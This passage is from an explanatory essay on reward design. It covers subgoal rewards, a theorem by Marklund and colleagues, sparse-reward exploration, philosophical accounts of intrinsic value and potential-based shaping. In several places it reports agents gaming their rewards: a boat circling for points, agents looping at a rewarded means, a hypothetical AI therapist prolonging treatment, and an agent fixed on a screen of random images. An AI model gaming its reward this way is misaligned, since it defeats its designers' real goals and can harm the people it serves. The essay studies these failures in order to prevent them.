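Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example of this kind. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. From there it passes through a means state, where the reward is −1, to an end state with a large positive reward, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the end state's reward is 100 and a full circuit takes 100 steps on average. The total reward is then 99 per circuit, or an average of 0.99 per step.

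Suppose the means now has a reward of 5, a twentieth of the end's reward, in place of its penalty. Going round earns the agent 105 per circuit, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and by the true reward it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. At the fork with the two doors, the agent lost 2 because of the padding. Here the padding is much smaller relative to the end's reward, yet it keeps the agent from ever collecting that reward.

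The agent goes in circles because it can't visit the valuable end often but can easily return to the means, even though being there is bad in itself. The soccer robot was probably in a similar situation, since goals are rare in soccer and the ball is always there to be touched. Rewards learned from people's choices can produce the same situation.

### Whether the agent wanted to go in circles

The boat went in circles because circling scored higher than finishing, and the score was the only measure the agent had learned from. The learning worked, but the score rewarded the wrong behavior.

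The bicycle is slightly weaker evidence. Randløv and Alstrøm observed that their reward function rewarded the circling, but that doesn't establish that circling yielded more reward than riding to the goal would have. An agent that has found a rewarding loop but never reached the goal has no experience from which to estimate the goal's value. In the chain at a gamma of 0.99, the goal is worth twice as much as the loop, yet an agent that had only visited the first two states might still stay there. More exploration would help that agent, but not the one with a gamma of 0.999, which would find the goal and still return to the loop.

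The evidence is much too thin to say that the boat came to want targets or points. During training, the same circling of the lagoon could come from a policy that steers towards any nearby target, one that has learned to repeat a particular turn at a particular spot, or one that somehow keeps track of the score and acts to raise it. OpenAI writes of an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success", which is fair as a description of what the boat did, but not as a claim about what was going on inside it.

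To tell them apart, someone would have to change the game after training. If the targets moved to another part of the course, the first policy would follow them and the second would keep circling in the old spot. If the targets stayed but no longer gave points, only a policy that tracked the score could be expected to leave. OpenAI's account describes no such test, and most trained policies of this kind carry on as before when the reward stops, because they change only during training.

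## The view that only ends should be scored

The simplest way to avoid both failures is to give subgoals no score. The key at the fork keeps its value of 10, but the agent earns no reward for picking it up, however often it does so. A route's total then equals what the agent gains by taking it.

### What to achieve, and how to achieve it

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's warning that an agent rewarded for subgoals "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal".

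*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), for example, scores a chess position at 1 if it is won, −1 if it is lost and 0 otherwise. A player cares about keeping the queen only because it helps them win, so keeping it earns no score of its own.

Suppose a chess agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its designer adds a reward for capturing pieces, worth 0.1 per point of their standard values (one point for a pawn, three for a bishop, nine for a queen). An agent that captures 30 points' worth of pieces and then loses gets 3 − 1 = 2, while one that captures 5 points' worth and wins quickly gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The piece values are a good guide to winning, but rewarding captures can make a loss score higher than a win.

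A designer who knows something useful about the task can put it in the agent's initial estimates of value instead, where experience can correct it if it is wrong. At the fork, suppose the designer wrongly believes that the locked room holds 15 and sets the agent's initial estimate for the key to 15. The agent knows that the open door is worth 12, so it goes right and finds 10. If it moves its estimate halfway towards each result, the estimate drops to 12.5 after one visit and 11.25 after two, and from then on the agent goes left. If the designer had added a reward of 5 for the key, going right would have kept earning 15 in total, and the agent would never have switched, because it takes rewards as given.

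(An estimate that is too low is harder to correct. If the designer had started the key at 5 and the locked room really held 15, the agent would go left and might never find out.)

The advice assumes that the designer can write the ends down. In chess the rules already define the end, but Van Roy thinks defining it is difficult and perhaps impossible in more complex domains. A designer who can't score the end at all needs a substitute to score, and leaving subgoals out doesn't provide one.

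### Why a means needs no utility of its own

Yudkowsky's distinction between utility and expected utility leads to the same conclusion. The ideal decision-maker in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* picks the action with the highest expected utility, as in the penicillin example. It makes the right choice even though means don't appear anywhere in this scheme.

In a programming language with separate types for utility and expected utility, supplying an expected utility where the program requires a utility would cause an error. The designer who rewards the key makes this mistake by entering 10, the expected utility of picking it up, as the utility of having it.

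He finds the same mistake in an argument about selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness. When someone objects that mothers have died to save their sons, the philosopher replies that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. But this only means the choice had the highest expected utility. It doesn't show which outcomes gave it that utility, and her son's survival could be one of them.

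Even when only ends are scored, assigning values to means helps a decision-maker find a plan in a reasonable time. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans, and checking them all is slow. But if the plan runs through a chain of states, and what an agent can do from each state doesn't depend on how it got there, a planner can work backwards from the end, checking four actions at each of ten states, or 40 in all. For each state it stores a single number for the value of everything that follows. That number is the state's instrumental value, which Yudkowsky calls "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

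A subgoal's stored value is useful only while the facts behind it hold. Getting into a car is normally a good step towards driving to the supermarket for chocolate. Ripping the door off with a steam shovel would also get you in, but the wrecked car would no longer get you to the chocolate. When a stored value fails in this way, Yudkowsky's planner discards it and works out the consequences again. If someone empties a locked room, this planner stops pursuing the key to it, while an agent with a reward of 10 for the key still pursues it.

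Yudkowsky also answers the worry that an agent will neglect a means unless it values the means for its own sake. He argues that a creature caring only about spreading its genes would eat even without a separate desire for food, because it would see that starving prevents reproduction. People likewise open car doors when they need to, without valuing open car doors as an end.

I think this argument is right about an agent that can work out what its actions lead to, but it is much weaker for one that can't. Yudkowsky himself says his scheme isn't an efficient way to make decisions in the real world.

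### How a small subgoal reward can ruin a policy

Even a modest reward for a subgoal can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment where this happens in a paper published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. They consider the defence that such a reward is harmless because it only encourages the agent to be where people already want it to be.

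The agent receives a proxy reward that conflates reward and value to some degree β, meaning that the proxy equals the mixture (1 − β)r + βV defined earlier, apart from scale and an added constant.

The environment is the three-state circuit from the previous section, with true rewards of 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state and a large M in the end state. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.

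If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state on each circuit, plus one at the means and one at the end. Each circuit earns −1 + 20 = 19 over those 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 at the means instead of −1, and is otherwise correct:

| Average per step | Going round | Staying at the means |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.21 | 1 |
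| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |

Under the proxy reward, staying at the means is nearly five times as good as going round, so the agent stays, and its true average reward is the lowest possible. Any proxy reward at the means above about 0.2, which is a hundredth of the reward at the end, would keep the agent there.

We can also work out how much conflation this takes. If we set V at 0 in the common state, it is about 18.6 at the means and 19.8 at the end. The means has nearly the same value as the end because the end is only one step away. With β at 0.1, the mixture gives the means

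0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 ≈ 0.96

and leaves the end at almost exactly 20. So the proxy in the table, with rewards of 0, 1 and 20, has a degree of conflation of about 0.10.

In fact about 0.06 is enough. When M is large and ε is small, the value of the means is close to M, so conflation raises its reward from −1 to about βM − 1. Going round earns about εM per step. The agent therefore prefers to stay when βM − 1 is greater than εM, or roughly when

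β > 1/M + ε

The threshold is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 when M is 20 and ε is 0.01, but only 0.002 when M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001.

This is the idea behind Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues. For any β above zero, if the proxy's degree of conflation is always at least β, then with a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that is best by the proxy has a true average of −1. Their proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, that means an M above 900, though we have just seen that 20 can be enough.

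The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however slight, there is an environment where it does damage. In a particular environment, a slight conflation can still be harmless. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a β of 0.05 gives the means a reward of about −0.02, and the agent still goes round as intended. But a designer couldn't tell which side of the threshold a subgoal reward falls on without knowing roughly how valuable the end is and how often the agent can reach it.

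### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. First, it has states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, such as the end in their example. Second, it has states with high value that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average, such as the means.

The harm from the mistaken reward at the means depends on how rare the end is. If ε were 0.5, the agent would leave the common state after two steps on average, and a circuit would take only four. Under the same proxy, going round would earn 5.25 per step (21/4), against 1 for staying. The agent would go round, and the mistaken reward would do no harm.

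They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A common treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer periods. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the therapist gets no more reward from that patient. If it is rewarded for every short period of resistance, it may get the most reward by continuing to prompt short periods and never moving on to longer ones. A responsible company would notice this and change the reward, but the therapist might then settle on another subgoal, which the company would also have to fix. Scoring only the cure would avoid these repeated fixes.

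The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example. They expect the problem to arise in many more complex environments with the same two properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They have proved that a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible policy, so such rewards are not always safe. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

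### When the end is too rare to learn from

The main objection to scoring only ends is that the agent may never reach one. Suppose a task takes ten steps, only one of the four possible actions is right at each step, and a wrong action ends the attempt. An agent that acts at random succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Until its first success, every attempt earns 0, so the agent can't learn from the reward that nine correct steps are better than none, even though the reward describes the end perfectly.

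*First return, then explore* (2020) gives the example of a household robot looking for a coffee machine. A designer could reward it only for reaching the machine, but it might need a long series of correct actions before it earned anything. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has become the standard test of this problem. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to go down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, go down another ladder, avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a golden key, all before the first reward. DQN, a well-known learning method that explores by occasionally acting at random, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames of the game. (That first reward is for a key, so even a reward for a subgoal can be too rare.)

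Language models have the same difficulty learning to solve mathematical problems. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (September 2026) describes learning from rare rewards for final outcomes as a long-standing challenge and proposes giving credit for partial progress.

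People who want to score only ends can agree that the agent needs guidance but reply that the guidance doesn't have to be a reward. If the agent knows what its actions lead to, it can plan. In the ten-step task, planning backwards from the end took 40 comparisons and didn't require a reward for any state along the way.

If the agent doesn't know what its actions lead to, it can explore more systematically. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that remembers the states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Suppose the agent in the ten-step task can return to any state it has reached and try one random action there. Even if it picks the state at random, it needs about 220 tries on average to finish, rather than a million, because it keeps its progress and never has to guess all ten steps correctly in a row.

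On Montezuma's Revenge, *Go-Explore* reports a score of over 43,000 without human knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. The later paper, *First return, then explore*, reports that the method solved all the Atari games on which algorithms had not yet outperformed humans, as well as a simulated robotics task with extremely rare rewards. These results are strong evidence that a rare reward need not stop an agent from learning, but they depended partly on simulation. The 2019 version could remove randomness from the game while it searched for a solution, whereas a robot in a kitchen can't remove the randomness around it. It then used imitation learning to train a policy that could carry out the solution reliably.

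By contrast, exploration methods that give the agent a bonus for finding something new make exploration a rewarded subgoal. One agent trained this way kept watching a screen of random images because new images kept earning it the bonus.

Trainers can also show the agent part of the solution. If an agent is given the first five of the ten steps, its chance of completing the rest at random rises from one in a million to one in 1,024. Several recent methods for training language models work this way. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding hints to a problem when all of a model's attempts are failing, while keeping the reward unchanged and giving no hints after training. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, describes putting partial solutions into difficult questions during training, then gradually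 withdrawing them as the model improves. In both cases, the model is rewarded only for getting the right answer.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* warns that hints can fail too, because a hint may make a problem easier without teaching the model anything it can use when the hint is gone. Trainers can detect this by testing the model without hints, since a model that has learned only to rely on them will do badly. The failure can be harder to detect when an agent has learned to collect a subgoal's reward, because that reward may raise the same score its designer uses to judge success.

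All these replies rely on something the designer may not have: a model of the environment, a way to return to earlier states, or a partial solution to show the agent. Without any of these, an agent scored only on ends can fail to ever receive its reward, even though the reward is correct.

Rewarding intermediate steps may not help even when a model never reaches the end and so earns no reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods designed for this problem, including rewards for intermediate steps, on a simple graph-search task. None led to any success on the test problems. Mixing easier problems into the training did work, with rewards only for correct final answers and no change to the learning algorithm. The model could sometimes solve the easier problems, so it had some successes to learn from. But this was one artificial task, and the easier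 problems were also a form of help that someone had to supply.

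## The view that a thing can count both as an end and as a means

Scoring only ends is straightforward when everything on the list is either an end or a means, but many things are both. Someone who runs for her health may also enjoy running. If she leaves running off her list because it is a means to health, she can easily leave out the enjoyment too, and her total will be too low. One answer is to score running only for the value it has apart from its effect on health.

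### Glaucon's three kinds of good

The idea that a thing can be good both as an end and as a means goes back at least to Plato. In Book II of the *Republic*, Glaucon sorts goods into three kinds: those people welcome for their own sake, such as joy and harmless pleasures; those they put up with only for their results, such as medical treatment and money-making; and those they want for both reasons, such as knowledge, sight and health. Socrates puts justice in this third class, which he considers the highest.

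Glaucon wants proof that justice is worth something in itself, since people might praise it only for the reputation it brings. He asks Socrates to leave the rewards out and imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. If that man still has the better life, justice must be worth something apart from its rewards.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon groups exercise with medical treatment as something we choose only for its results. Many runners would disagree, because they also value running for itself. Whether exercise is only a means depends on the person, so no single list can settle it for everyone.

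### How money becomes part of happiness

John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. But in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism*, he allows that people can come to want a means for its own sake. Money, he writes, is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". But people associate it with what it buys, and some end up wanting the money itself, often intensely. People can come to want virtue in the same way. Those who love it disinterestedly want it as a part of their happiness, no longer as a means to it.

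G. E. Moore thought that Mill had contradicted himself. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he points out that Mill argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, but then admitted that they also desire money and virtue. Calling money a part of happiness doesn't help much if happiness means pleasure, because money isn't a feeling. The pleasure of owning money could be part of happiness, though, and that may be the most Mill can claim under his theory.

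If Mill is right, money can overlap with happiness in two ways. Suppose a miser's happiness comes to 10, of which 4 is his pleasure in having money, 3 comes from what the money buys, and 3 has nothing to do with money. If he adds 7 for the money, he gets 17. He has then counted twice both his pleasure in having money, which is part of his happiness, and the happiness he gets from what it buys, which is an effect of the money. Philosophers have mostly dealt with these two kinds of overlap separately.

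### The subtraction test

A thing's own value is whatever value it would still have if the further end were out of reach. That part can have its own score. The rest of its value comes from the further end, which already has a score, so scoring that part too would count the same value twice.

Suppose exercise is worth 3 to the runner as enjoyment and 5 through her health. If exercise stopped improving her health, she would still have the 3 from enjoyment. So exercise counts for 3 in its own right and health counts for 5, for a total of 8. She might also rate exercise at 8, which correctly measures what she would lose by giving it up. But if she then adds 5 for health, she counts health twice and gets 13.

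Leaving out the enjoyment and counting health twice can both lead her to rank her options wrongly. Say she has one free evening a week and could spend it at a running club, at a physiotherapy class that she would neither like nor dislike, or in a choir:

| Option | Enjoyment | Health | Correct total | Exercise given no score | Exercise scored at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running club | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
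| Physiotherapy | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Choir | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The choir is the best choice and running comes second. If she leaves out her enjoyment of running, running drops below physiotherapy. If she gives exercise its own score of 8 in addition to the score for health, running beats the choir.

The value that remains can also be negative. An unpleasant treatment might be worth −2 in itself and 5 through its effect on health, for a total of 3. If the treatment couldn't work, only the −2 would remain, and it belongs in the total just as the runner's 3 does.

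She also has to subtract what exercise adds to every other end that has its own score. If meeting friends on her runs is worth 2 to her, subtracting only the health value leaves 5, which is 3 for enjoyment and 2 for friendship. Exercise should then score 5 unless friendship is also on her list, in which case a score of 5 would count friendship twice.

Likewise, if the list already has a line for enjoyment, as in the table, the 3 belongs there and shouldn't be counted again under exercise. W. D. Ross reasoned this way too. According to Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Ross left aesthetic enjoyment off his list of basic goods because he took it to be a blend of pleasure and insight into the object, and the list already included pleasure and knowledge.

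A defender of scoring only ends could accept all of this and say that enjoyment is the end and exercise only causes it. That seems right for the runner, and both views give 8. The disagreement is more serious over things that seem valuable for their own sake, apart from any pleasure they give, as Socrates thought justice was.

Moore's test removes everything except the thing itself, while the subtraction test removes only the further ends it serves, so the two can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake. In a universe containing nothing else, it would be just a pen. If we suppose only that it can no longer write, it is still the pen Lincoln used, and it keeps whatever value it has for that reason. The subtraction test is better for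 scoring because people compare plans in a world that has a history.

### Wholes and their parts

The subtraction test deals with causes, such as the effect of exercise on health. Double counting can also happen when one thing is part of another, as with the miser's pleasure in his money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which together make a whole worth 60. The whole also contains each pair of these goods, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. If we add the values of the pairs to those of the single goods, the total rises from 60 to 180, although nothing has been added to the whole.

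Each of those values is intrinsic, so scoring only ends wouldn't prevent the error. In 1967 the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that we seem to need a narrower idea, basic intrinsic value, to avoid distortions like this one. A thing has basic intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake and its goodness doesn't come from the goodness of its parts or of anything else. We add up only the basic values. In the example, only the three single goods have basic value, not the pairs, so the total goes back to 60.

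A life can have intrinsic value that isn't basic. As Heathwood explains, a good life is good for the person living it, and not because of anything further it brings about. But at least part of its goodness comes from the good things that happen in it. Someone who scored those things and then added a score for the life would count them twice.

Harman didn't say precisely what makes a value basic. Feldman's *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000) is one of the few attempts to do so. According to the Stanford entry, Feldman holds that a basic value has a definite size, that its surroundings can't cancel it, and that we can find the value of a whole world by adding up the basic values in it.

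Being part of something is different from being a means to it. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, distinguishes them in two ways. A means gets its value from what it causes, while a whole typically gets its value from what it contains. A whole that gets its value this way still has "final value", meaning it is good for its own sake, which a means need not have. A pleasant evening with friends is good for its own sake, though only because of the pleasures in it. The bus ride to it may be good only because it gets someone there.

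So the idea of basic value wouldn't by itself catch the double counting in the runner's 13, because neither health nor exercise is a part of the other. The 5 has to come out of the exercise score because exercise doesn't have that value for its own sake. Anyone checking a list for double counting needs to ask whether each score is for something good in itself, and then whether another line already includes that good as a part.

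The two kinds of overlap can also occur together. Perrine describes George, who drinks his favourite beer after a hard day. It is then true that George experiences some pleasure, that he experiences some pleasure in his beer, and that he experiences a great deal of pleasure in his beer. All three are effects of drinking the beer, and each seems good, but there is only one episode of pleasure. If that episode is worth 6, drinking the beer is worth 6 as a means, whereas adding up the three effects would give as much as 18.

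### How finely to describe a good

George's beer is also a problem for the best-known attempts to define basic value. Michael Zimmerman proposes, roughly, that something has basic value if it is good for its own sake and none of its parts is. This works for the whole worth 60, where only the single goods have basic value because the pairs contain smaller goods.

Perrine (2018), in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, argues that this proposal leads to a contradiction. Suppose that George's great pleasure in his beer has basic value. Nobody can have great pleasure without having some pleasure, or think of the first without thinking of the second. So on the usual accounts of when one state of affairs is part of another, George's having some pleasure is part of his having great pleasure. His having some pleasure also seems good. His great pleasure therefore has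 a part that is good for its own sake, and by Zimmerman's definition it can't have basic value. The same argument would work against almost anything else we might call basic.

Zimmerman could reply that "George has some pleasure" is too vague to have any value. Perrine finds this hard to believe, and borrows an example from Noah Lemos to show why. Suppose all we know is that Carla performed a virtuous act and Anita performed a vicious one. We should surely be gladder about Carla's act than Anita's. But if vague facts have no value, neither fact would be better than the other.

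A better argument for Zimmerman's side is that Carla's virtuous act might be courageously defending an innocent person or paying her electricity bill on time. The description "a virtuous act" fits both, so it can't be worth what each of them is worth. Perrine answers that it is worth a range. If paying the bill is the least valuable virtuous act, worth 1, and the bravest defence is worth 10, then a virtuous act is worth something between 1 and 10, whichever act it was. This seems reasonable, and it leaves vague facts with some value.

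Instead of Zimmerman's definition, Perrine suggests that a basic good is one whose description includes everything that bears on how glad we ought to be and leaves out everything that doesn't. "George had great pleasure in his beer on a Tuesday" includes too much, because the day makes no difference, and "George had some pleasure" includes too little. On this definition, a basic good can have good parts, as long as those parts aren't also basic.

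This avoids the contradiction but doesn't determine what to put on a list. A hedonist might think only the amount of George's pleasure matters. Someone else might think it also matters what he took pleasure in, or whether he deserved it. They would describe the basic good differently, and Perrine means his account to leave that open.

### Reasons that carry weight

People often decide what to do by listing reasons instead of goods, and reasons overlap too. Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, start from the familiar picture of a balance, where reasons for an option are marbles in one pan and reasons against it are marbles in the other. This picture rests on an assumption they call the separability thesis, that each reason adds its own weight whatever else is in the pan.

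Some reasons plainly don't add weight in this way. If someone likes red things, the fact that a toy letterbox is red is a reason for her to buy it, and so is the fact that it is bright red. But the two facts together don't give her twice as much reason to buy it as one alone.

Maguire and Snedegar keep the idea of weighing reasons but divide reasons into two sorts. Load-bearing reasons add weight. Derivative reasons count as reasons only because of their connection to a load-bearing one, and they add no weight of their own. In one of their examples, Bill needs protection from a disease, and pressing a button will give him two vaccines, either of which would be enough. Pressing the button gives him the first vaccine, gives him the second, and vaccinates him. Each of these facts is a reason to press it, but plausibly only the last is load-bearing. If vaccinating Bill is worth 10, the case for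 pressing the button is also worth 10, however many of these reasons we mention.

Unlike the idea of basic value, this distinction covers causes. Suppose going to the shop would be good because you would enjoy eating a doughnut. The fact that the shop sells doughnuts is also a reason to go, but a derivative one, because it only explains how going would get you a doughnut.

A single fact can also be a reason that derives from two load-bearing reasons at once. If your mother would like a doughnut too, the fact that the shop sells them is a reason to go "twice over". If she then phones to say that she doesn't want one, she no longer gives you a reason to go, but your own wish for a doughnut supports going as much as before. Maguire and Snedegar take this as a sign that there were two contributions, not a single large one. The example works like the subtraction test, except that one of the reasons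 is actually removed and not just imagined away.

The same is true of the runner's exercise. "I would get some exercise" is a good reason to join the running club, but all its weight comes from the enjoyment, worth 3, and the health, worth 5, so exercise adds nothing to the total once those are counted.

Maguire and Snedegar think that ordinary people avoid double counting without any theory. Nobody listing the pros and cons of a toy letterbox would write down both "red" and "bright red" (unless they also liked bright things). That is probably true of the letterbox, where the overlap is obvious from the words, but less true of transport appraisals that list both accidents prevented and the money saved by preventing them.

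Maguire and Snedegar's account also faces the difficulty about descriptions. If a load-bearing reason is one that promotes something valuable, the valuable things may overlap. When a treat makes a dog called Pearl happy, it is good that Pearl is happy and good that someone is happy, but these aren't two separate goods. They acknowledge that anyone who explains reasons by values will need an account of basic value to deal with this.

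### When the two values can't be separated

The subtraction test assumes that the means would keep its own value if the further end were out of reach, but this isn't always so. Suppose the runner enjoys running largely because she believes it will make her healthier. If her doctor told her that running would make no difference to her health, her enjoyment would fall from 3 to 1.

The test would then give exercise a score of 1, and adding 5 for health makes 6. But a runner who is getting healthier and knows it has 3 in enjoyment and 5 in health, which makes 8, so the total based on the test is 2 too low.

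Scoring exercise and health by what she would lose without each of them goes wrong in the other direction. Without the exercise, but with the same health from some other source, she would lose 3. Without the health, she would lose 7, which is the 5 plus the 2 of enjoyment that depended on it. These losses add up to 10 because they count the 2 twice. When the values are separable, as they were at first, the losses are 3 and 5, which add up to the correct total of 8. Comparing the sum of the losses with the total can therefore reveal this problem.

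Defenders of the test can reply that the doctor took away both the runner's better health and her expectation of it. To take away only the health, we should suppose that running no longer improves her health but she hasn't found out. She would enjoy her runs as much as before, because the enjoyment depended on her belief, which she still has. The remainder is therefore 3, and the total is 8 again.

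This works if pleasure is worth the same whether or not the belief behind it is true. But many people would say that a runner who is happily mistaken about her health has something less valuable than one who is right. If so, some of the value belongs to the pleasure and the health together. Moore believed that this happens often, and that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives C. D. Broad's example of two tunes that are each pleasing but make a cacophony when played together.

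Reasons can interact in this way too. Maguire and Snedegar mention a case in which it is both hot and raining. Each would be a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat less unpleasant. They handle such cases by settling how much each reason weighs in the circumstances before putting any of them on the balance. For the runner, this means finding out whether running is improving her health. Her enjoyment counts for 3 if it is and 1 if it isn't.

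That reply gets the total right, but exercise no longer has one score that she can use everywhere. Suppose running has an even chance of improving her health, and she will learn early on whether it does. Its expected worth is 4.5, halfway between 8 and 1. If she gave the enjoyment a fixed score of 3, she would get 5.5, and with a fixed score of 1 she would get 3.5. Both are wrong because her enjoyment depends on whether running improves her health.

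Some things may be valuable for their own sake because they are useful, which makes the subtraction test even less helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christine Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. She thinks people value such luxurious instruments for their own sake, but only on the condition that they are useful. The pan might be worth 10 for cooking and, while it is useful, another 2 for its own sake. If we suppose that nobody can cook any more, both values disappear, so the test gives 0 instead of 2 for the pan's value for its own sake.

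Here it is better to keep the end and replace the means. Compare the enamelled pan with a plain one that cooks just as well. The cooking is worth 10 either way, so any preference for the enamelled pan shows what it is worth apart from the cooking, which is 2. This comparison also works for the runner who needs to believe that she will be healthier. We compare her running with a physiotherapy class that would improve her health by the same amount, and the difference is 3. (Ross would probably have said that the pan itself has no such value, and that what is good is the fact that it plays a certain role in our lives. The 2 would still go into the total once.)

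The comparison gives the value of the means when the end is reached, so it can't replace checking whether the end will be reached. It also has to be repeated if the means has different effects in another plan. Jonathan Dancy goes further and argues that the value a thing has for its own sake can change with its context, even from good to bad, in ways too open-ended to fit a general rule. If he is right, there may be no list of conditions for choosing between the 3 and the 1, and the runner would have to judge each plan as a whole.

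## The view that subgoals should be paid for as progress

An agent that has never opened either door at the fork would benefit from a sign that picking up the key is a step forward. It gets no such sign if the key carries no reward, but a reward of 10 leads it down the wrong path. The designer could instead give the agent 10 for picking up the key and subtract 10 when it puts the key down or uses it.

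Under this scheme, an agent that goes right gets 10 for the key. Behind the locked door it gains another 10 but loses the 10 it got for the key, so it ends up with 10. The open door still gives 12, so the agent correctly goes left. If it keeps picking up the key and putting it down, it gains 10 and loses 10 each time. This fixes both the wrong ranking and the repeated collection, and the agent still gets a reward as soon as it has the key.

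The payment works like an advance on wages. It brings part of the end's reward forward without adding to it.

Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general rule, potential-based shaping, in the 1999 paper that traced agents' circling to bonuses of the wrong form.

### The formula

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). This is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus an extra reward of

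F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent learns from the sum of the two rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the designer still evaluates the agent by the original reward alone. At the fork, the state of holding the key has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0.

The term "potential" comes from physics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to the potential in a force field such as gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, however many hills they climbed.

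The same formula repairs the chain of four states, where a bonus of 3 for each forward step could make a patient agent go back and forth for ever. Klassen gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Let the goal have a potential of 0, since the run ends there and the agent can earn nothing more. With gamma at 0.99, the rewards are:

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
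| First state to second | −1 | 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 | 1.97 |
| Second to third | −1 | 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94 | 1.94 |
| Third to fourth | −1 | 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 | 1.91 |
| Fourth to goal | 100 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 91 |
| Second back to first | −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −4 |

Going straight to the goal is now worth

1.97 + 0.99 × 1.94 + 0.99² × 1.91 + 0.99³ × 91 ≈ 94.1

Without the extra rewards, it is worth −1 − 0.99 − 0.99² + 0.99³ × 100, which is also about 94.1.

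A lap between the first two states is worth 1.97 − 0.99 × 4 = −1.99, and repeating it forever is worth −1.99 / (1 − 0.99²) = −100. This again matches the chain without extra rewards, where a looping agent loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. With the bonuses of 3, the same loop was worth 51.

A patient agent no longer prefers the loop either. At a gamma of 0.999, the loop was worth 501 with bonuses. With potentials, it is worth −1,000, while going to the goal is worth about 96.7.

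The agent loses 9 on the last forward step, as it reaches the goal. This deduction cancels the rewards it received for progress along the way. If the designer left it out, those rewards would stay in the total, like the extra reward for the key at the fork.

### Why the payments cancel

The chain is not a special case. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its extra rewards, each discounted for the step at which it arrives, add up to

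(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + γ³Φ(s₃) − …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If gamma is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which the designer fixed before the agent acted. So from a given start, the extra rewards change every policy's return by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

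In the chain, the first state has a potential of 0, so the totals don't change for an agent that starts there. An agent that starts in the fourth state, which has a potential of 9, gets 91 instead of 100 for going to the goal and −109 instead of −100 for looping. Both totals are 9 lower, so going to the goal still earns 200 more than looping.

This is the same cancellation that leaves only the price of the car when economists add up value added.

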